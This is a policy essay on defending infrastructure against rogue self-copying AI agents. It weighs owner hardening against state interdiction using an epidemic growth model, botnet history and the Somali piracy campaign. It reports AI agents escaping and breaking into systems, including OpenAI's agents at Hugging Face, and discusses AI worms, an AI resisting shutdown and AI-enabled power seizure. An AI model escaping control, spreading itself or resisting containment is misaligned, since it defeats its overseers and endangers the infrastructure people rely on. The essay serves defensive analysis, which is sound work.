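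China's public documents show what its officials intend to prepare for, but not how well they could respond. There is no public record of China stopping a rogue agent, and officials may fail to notice one despite their wide powers. A local company that fears punishment may hide an incident even if the law requires it to report within an hour. Chinese orders also do not bind foreign data centres, so China would need another government's help to remove a copy running in Frankfurt. The United States would likewise need China's help to remove one in Shanghai.

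## Whether hardening and interdiction can be run separately

If a rogue agent is running in a data centre in Frankfurt, a water utility in Ohio can't stop it there, and the officials who might be able to stop it don't run the utility's pumps. This suggests that owners could rely on simple defences while the state keeps any autonomous AI built to hunt other AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

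1. Owners can harden their systems well enough without autonomous AI.
2. Interdiction needs legal powers, and perhaps autonomous AI systems, that few organisations should hold.
3. Hardening and interdiction need little coordination with each other.
4. Therefore, a country can confine autonomous defence to the state.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Owners that need autonomous AI will have to run it themselves. If hardening and interdiction need close coordination, the state's AI may have to work inside owners' networks, which would undo much of the benefit of the division.

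### The case for each premise

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that engineers should harden infrastructure with physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system couldn't get around. For example, power stations could have a physical shutdown that no hacker can bypass, and require two people to authorise a restart. Sharma and Pursiainen also want to limit AI autonomy in infrastructure, whereas Li and Zhu think fixed rules can't keep up with an attacker that adapts. Their disagreement matters most for power grids, which may have to contain an intruder within seconds and still stay connected.

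The premise about interdiction contains a claim about legal powers and one about technology. Few people dispute that entering a stranger's computer should require official approval, but a lot of interdiction doesn't involve entering one. A cloud company, for example, can close a customer's account.

The claim about technology is weaker, because nobody has shown that interdiction needs AI tools that hunt rogue systems. Vermeer proposed such tools, and Gruetzemacher thinks one would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, which is a good reason for few organisations to have one. But OpenAI stopped its own agents in July 2026 without one, by ending their test runs.

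The claim that hardening and interdiction need little coordination has the least support. American policy has assumed since PDD-63 in 1998 that they need a good deal. Some of the work can still be done separately, since a firewall works the same way whoever is attacking and the police can seize a server without knowing how the targeted infrastructure works.

### A model of growth and removal

A simple model shows how the two tasks affect each other. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses. As *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) explains, an infected computer has some chance each day of infecting another (the virus's birth rate) and some chance that its owner will discover and remove the virus (the death rate). If the death rate is higher, the virus dies out.

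Suppose each copy of a rogue agent would start b new copies a day if nothing stopped it. Hardening blocks a share h of those attempts, and defenders remove a share r of the running copies each day. While copies are still rare, their number grows at a daily rate of

b(1 − h) − r.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the model.

| | b | h | r | Growth per day | Ten copies become, after 30 days |
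|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.10 | About 200 |
| **Faster removal** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.05 | About 2 |
| **Better hardening** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.05 | About 2 |
| **Half of each improvement** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.175 | −0.05 | About 2 |

In the starting case, the number of copies doubles in about seven days. With either improvement, it halves in about 14 days. This seems to support running the two tasks separately, because owners can improve h and the state can improve r without consulting each other, and their effects add together.

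But how well one side has to do depends on how well the other does. At a removal rate of 0.1 per day, a copy survives for ten days on average, and owners have to block more than 80 percent of the agent's attempts for it to die out. If the state took 30 days to find each copy, owners would have to block more than 93 percent.

Hardening matters even more against a faster agent. If b is 2 instead of 0.5 and owners block 60 percent of attempts, defenders have to remove the average copy within 30 hours. Blocking 90 percent gives them five days, which is more realistic for an investigation that needs a warrant.

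An agent that keeps growing eventually runs short of new machines. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give Kephart and White's full equation, which includes this effect. With I running copies and N machines that could host one, it becomes

dI/dt = b(1 − h)I(1 − I/N) − rI.

The number of copies then levels off at N[1 − r/(b(1 − h))], which is half the machines in the starting case. If hardening rose from 60 to 70 percent, the agent would still survive, but on a third of the machines. Weak removal can therefore leave a permanent population of agents. *AgentWorm* (2026), which modelled an attack spreading between AI agents, got a similar result when clean-up removed 5 percent of infections in each cycle.

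### What the model omits

The model treats h as fixed, but an agent can try again. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated virtual network. Its individual attacks often failed, but its copies kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded. If each independent attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65 percent. Retrying slows the agent, but it also makes a defence that stops nine attempts in ten much weaker than it sounds, though it doesn't help against a one-way data link.

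The worm's AI model was also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so defenders would have far more places to search than they would for the most capable models.

An agent may also learn. If it finds a new flaw in a common pump controller, h could drop overnight at every utility that uses the controller. And an average hides weak targets. If h averages 0.9 because nine utilities in ten are impossible to breach and the tenth has no protection, the agent can stay permanently in the unprotected ones.

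Connections are also uneven, whereas Kephart and White's model assumes that every computer has roughly the same number of contacts. Chakrabarti and colleagues showed that on other networks the threshold depends on the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections, a number that rises when a few computers have very many contacts. If a contractor is connected to 100 utilities that have no links to each other, the average number of connections is about two but the largest eigenvalue is 10, so an infection could persist at about a fifth of the spread rate that Kephart and White's model predicts.

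*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an attack that spread between AI agents through material they shared. Of the infected agents, 53 percent infected no others, and the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of the transmissions. If rogue agents spread between companies as unevenly, securing one large contractor could limit the spread more than securing dozens of small utilities.

The model also starts with an agent already loose and includes no later escapes. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an AI agent can go rogue by "accidental mutation", without contact with another rogue agent. If a new agent escaped every ten days while the existing copies declined by 5 percent a day, defenders would face about two running copies on average, indefinitely. Interdiction would then have to be a permanent service instead of a single operation.

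Finally, the model assumes that r and h don't affect each other. This is the premise about coordination in mathematical form, so the model can't be evidence for it.

### Evidence from older viruses and botnets

White and colleagues at IBM studied six years of data from several hundred thousand office computers and found that even successful viruses took months or years to become common. One explanation is that people mostly exchanged software with others nearby, a limit that doesn't apply to an agent that can scan the whole internet.

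Their data also suggest that lasting changes in computers mattered more than short bursts of virus removal. In early 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on huge numbers of computers on 6 March. People rushed to check their machines and removed many viruses, mostly of other kinds. Reports of viruses fell for a few months and then rose again. The Brain virus spread when people started a machine from an infected floppy disk, so it nearly disappeared after computers began to start up from hard disks. The switch to hard disks worked as very good hardening, although nobody made it to stop viruses.

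Conficker is the best evidence that interdiction can work without help from the owners of infected machines. The worm began to spread in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Infected computers checked 250 new web domains every day for instructions. Microsoft, internet registries and security researchers blocked those domains or registered them first, and by 2015 the attackers had long abandoned the botnet.

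However, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million computers were still infected six years later, and that national centres set up to help people clean their machines had made no visible difference. Other criminals could use the infected machines, some of which also had another botnet's software on them.

The Mozi botnet recovered because the devices it targeted were still vulnerable. It infected routers, video recorders and similar devices, which passed the malware to each other without a central server. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that removed it. About two years later, *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reported an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, not far below an earlier count of about 17,000 for 2022. Nobody was maintaining Mozi any more, but it could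 still spread through the same flaws.

A rogue agent that makes its own decisions would be more like Mozi than Conficker, since blocking a web address wouldn't deprive it of instructions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own. Arresting the person responsible might prevent further releases of a worm, but with a self-copying agent there may be nobody to arrest. Interdiction then means removing copies, and how long they stay gone depends on how many vulnerable machines remain.

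### Somali piracy

Shipping companies and navies divided their work in much the same way off Somalia. Owners fitted razor wire, had their ships sail faster and hired armed guards. The European Union, NATO and a US-led coalition sent warships to patrol, and several countries sent warships independently. The guards defended the ship they were on, while the navies could board and seize pirates' boats. From 2008 the UN Security Council allowed foreign navies to pursue pirates into Somali waters with the Somali government's consent.

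The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from ships, recorded a steep fall in attacks:

| | Attacks by Somali pirates | Hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| **2010** | 219 | 49 |
| **2011** | 237 | 28 |
| **2012** | 75 | 14 |
| **2013** | 15 | 2 |

In 2011 pirates attacked slightly more ships than the year before but captured far fewer, which suggests that ships had become harder to board. Supporters of armed guards often pointed out that pirates had never hijacked a ship with guards aboard. But owners who hired guards may also have been more careful in other ways, and navies were breaking up pirate groups before they could attack.

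The fall in attacks in 2012 is harder to explain. More ships had guards by then, but navies had also become more aggressive, and in May EU forces destroyed pirates' boats on a Somali beach. Other countries had imprisoned hundreds of pirates, and a new maritime police force was operating in Puntland, the region where many of them were based. All this happened within about two years, so the yearly totals can't show how much of the fall was due to shipowners and how much to governments.

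Ships and navies also coordinated closely. Ships reported their positions to a British naval office in Dubai and followed a patrolled corridor through the Gulf of Aden. Many had a citadel, a fortified room where the crew could hide and radio for help. Navies would normally consider storming a captured ship only if the whole crew was in the citadel and could communicate with them. When pirates boarded the *Magellan Star* in September 2010, its 11 crew members locked themselves in, and US Marines retook the ship the next day. The citadel let the Marines attack with less risk to the crew, but it would only have delayed the pirates if no warship had been nearby.

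Both protections later weakened. NATO ended its mission in 2016, and at the start of 2023 the shipping industry stopped designating the Indian Ocean as a high-risk area. From November 2023, attacks by the Houthi movement in Yemen drew warships to the Red Sea. That December, Somali pirates seized the cargo ship *Ruen*, their first hijacking of a merchant ship since 2017. Indian commandos freed its 17 remaining crew three months later. In March 2024 pirates captured the *Abdullah* and held its 23 crew for about a month, reportedly until they received a ransom. These hijackings show that the threat remained, but they don't establish whether the pirates succeeded because there were fewer patrols or because owners had become less careful.

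Piracy is an easier test of separation than rogue AI would be. Pirates need boats and calm weather, and capturing one ship doesn't let them copy themselves onto the next. A navy can also spot a pirate boat more easily than an investigator can find an agent among ordinary customers in a data centre. Even against pirates, shipowners and navies had to work together.

### Whether state protection makes owners careless

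People tend to take less care when someone else protects them or bears part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example of two utilities, a utility whose neighbour is protected would pay up to 200 for its own protection. If the state halved the risk of a breach, the utility would pay at most 100.

Spending less when the danger falls can be sensible for owners, but it can also cancel out the state's work. In the growth model, if the state raises r from 0.1 to 0.25, the agent declines as long as owners keep blocking 60 percent of attempts. If they block less than 50 percent, it grows again. At 30 percent, it grows as fast as it did before the state raised r.

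Something like this may have happened at sea. In March 2017 pirates captured the *Aris 13*, a slow tanker taking a shortcut close to the Somali coast without armed guards. After years with hardly any attacks, its operators had less reason to pay for a longer route or for protection. But one ship is weak evidence that shipowners in general had become less careful, and many other ships still followed the industry's advice.

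The effect is probably smaller for utilities than it would be if the government paid for their losses. Interdiction doesn't repair a flooded pumping station or compensate its customers, and it usually comes too late to help the first victim. Binding standards can also keep hardening from declining when attacks become rare.

AI developers may be the bigger problem, because they have less reason to pay for secure test networks if public agencies hunt down every escaped agent at taxpayers' expense. Charging a developer for the search would restore some of that incentive, as long as it doesn't also encourage the developer to hide an escape.

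### Evidence and access

Interdiction is faster when owners supply evidence. OpenAI recognised its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only after the two companies compared credentials. In the growth model, if better evidence cut the average time to find a copy from ten days to four, that alone would make the number of copies fall instead of grow. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, also stressed the value of central reporting and response, but within an organisation, where somebody already has the authority to clean every machine, which nobody has over a whole country's computers.

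This is a serious objection to the premise about coordination, but most of the necessary contact is limited. A utility has to keep good records, send them out promptly and receive warnings. It could send the records through a one-way link, so that investigators can see them without gaining a route into the plant. None of this requires the state's AI to operate inside the utility.

Removing a copy from an owner's machine is harder. If the owner can't do it, officials need to enter the system with the owner's consent, a warrant or a step-in power. They could still remove the copy by hand or with fixed commands, as the FBI did when it removed web shells from Exchange servers. But with thousands of machines to clean, they would be tempted to let an AI agent choose the commands, and a mistake could damage equipment they don't understand.

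Officials also need developers' records and may have to rely on voluntary cooperation to get them. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts how to reduce such harms. The experts considered mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising options and preferred incentives to find and disclose risks. But they answered in early 2025, and the incidents of 2026 may have made compulsory measures more likely.

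### Emergency measures that cut off utilities

The strongest forms of interdiction can damage the infrastructure that owners are trying to keep running. Gruetzemacher divides emergency measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect a single facility, for example by isolating one data centre. The next cause larger interruptions, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. The most extreme is a widespread shutdown of power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

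He suggests using each class of measure only when the harm from the AI reaches roughly the harm the measure would cause. Resilience therefore affects when officials would act. Suppose they expect a rogue agent to cause $10 billion of damage, while disconnecting a region from the internet would cost $15 billion, mostly because water and hospital services would fail. They would probably hesitate. If those services could run offline and the cost fell to $4 billion, officials could act sooner. Acting sooner matters because the number of copies doubles every week in the growth model's starting case.

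Utilities might also have to stay disconnected for a long time. Gruetzemacher distinguishes between containment, which stops the agent from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes it. If officials restored connections after containment alone, hidden copies could start running again. Being able to run a waterworks by hand for two days helps little if the search for those copies takes two weeks.

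Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for many accidents. These disconnect systems automatically when they cross a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. They could suit non-agentic defence well, because a fixed rule can trigger them. Against an AI that deliberately resists, he wants officials to escalate step by step, with national-security approval for the harsher measures. Owners could install many of the circuit-breakers themselves, but they would need to know in advance which connections the government might cut and for how long.

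His paper proposes a framework and doesn't test it on a real or simulated incident. It also leaves out detection and international coordination, which caused many of the problems in 2026. He says resilience is politically easier to achieve than slowing AI development. That may be true, but even modest hardening can be contentious, as it was when states successfully opposed the EPA's water inspections in 2023. His suggestion that strong resilience might deter an AI from trying to seize control is more speculative, because it assumes the AI would weigh its chances of success.

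### Who controls the state's agents

If only the government owns AI agents that can break into computers, it could turn them against journalists, opposition parties or courts. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, because leaders would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. An agent trained to obey might carry out an illegal order that a police officer could refuse, and it could complete thousands of searches before its supervisors had finished reviewing the first.

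Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for defensive technologies that don't depend on a central authority. Widespread hardening fits that idea better than letting many companies run agents that enter other people's computers, which would create more attackers and more agents that could exceed their limits. The American programme announced in August 2026 would only partly decentralise the hacking, since the work would be spread among contractors but two officials would approve every operation.

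Independent approval, which Japan's active cyber defence law normally requires, could reduce the danger of a state monopoly. For autonomous agents, a government could also separate the agency that builds them from the one that decides when to use them, and give an outside body records that neither agency can alter. These checks would slow some operations, and a government determined to abuse its agents might remove the checks. Gruetzemacher warns that a recovery that restored infrastructure but concentrated power would be inadequate, so any emergency powers would need an end date.

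No government would have a worldwide monopoly. If the United States and China both used agents to hunt the same rogue system, each might mistake the other's agents for an attack.

Strong hardening also limits what a state's own agents can do. A one-way link keeps out a government's agent as well as a rogue one. Officials may therefore ask owners for special access so that government agents can work inside their systems in an emergency. An intruder that found this access could use it too.
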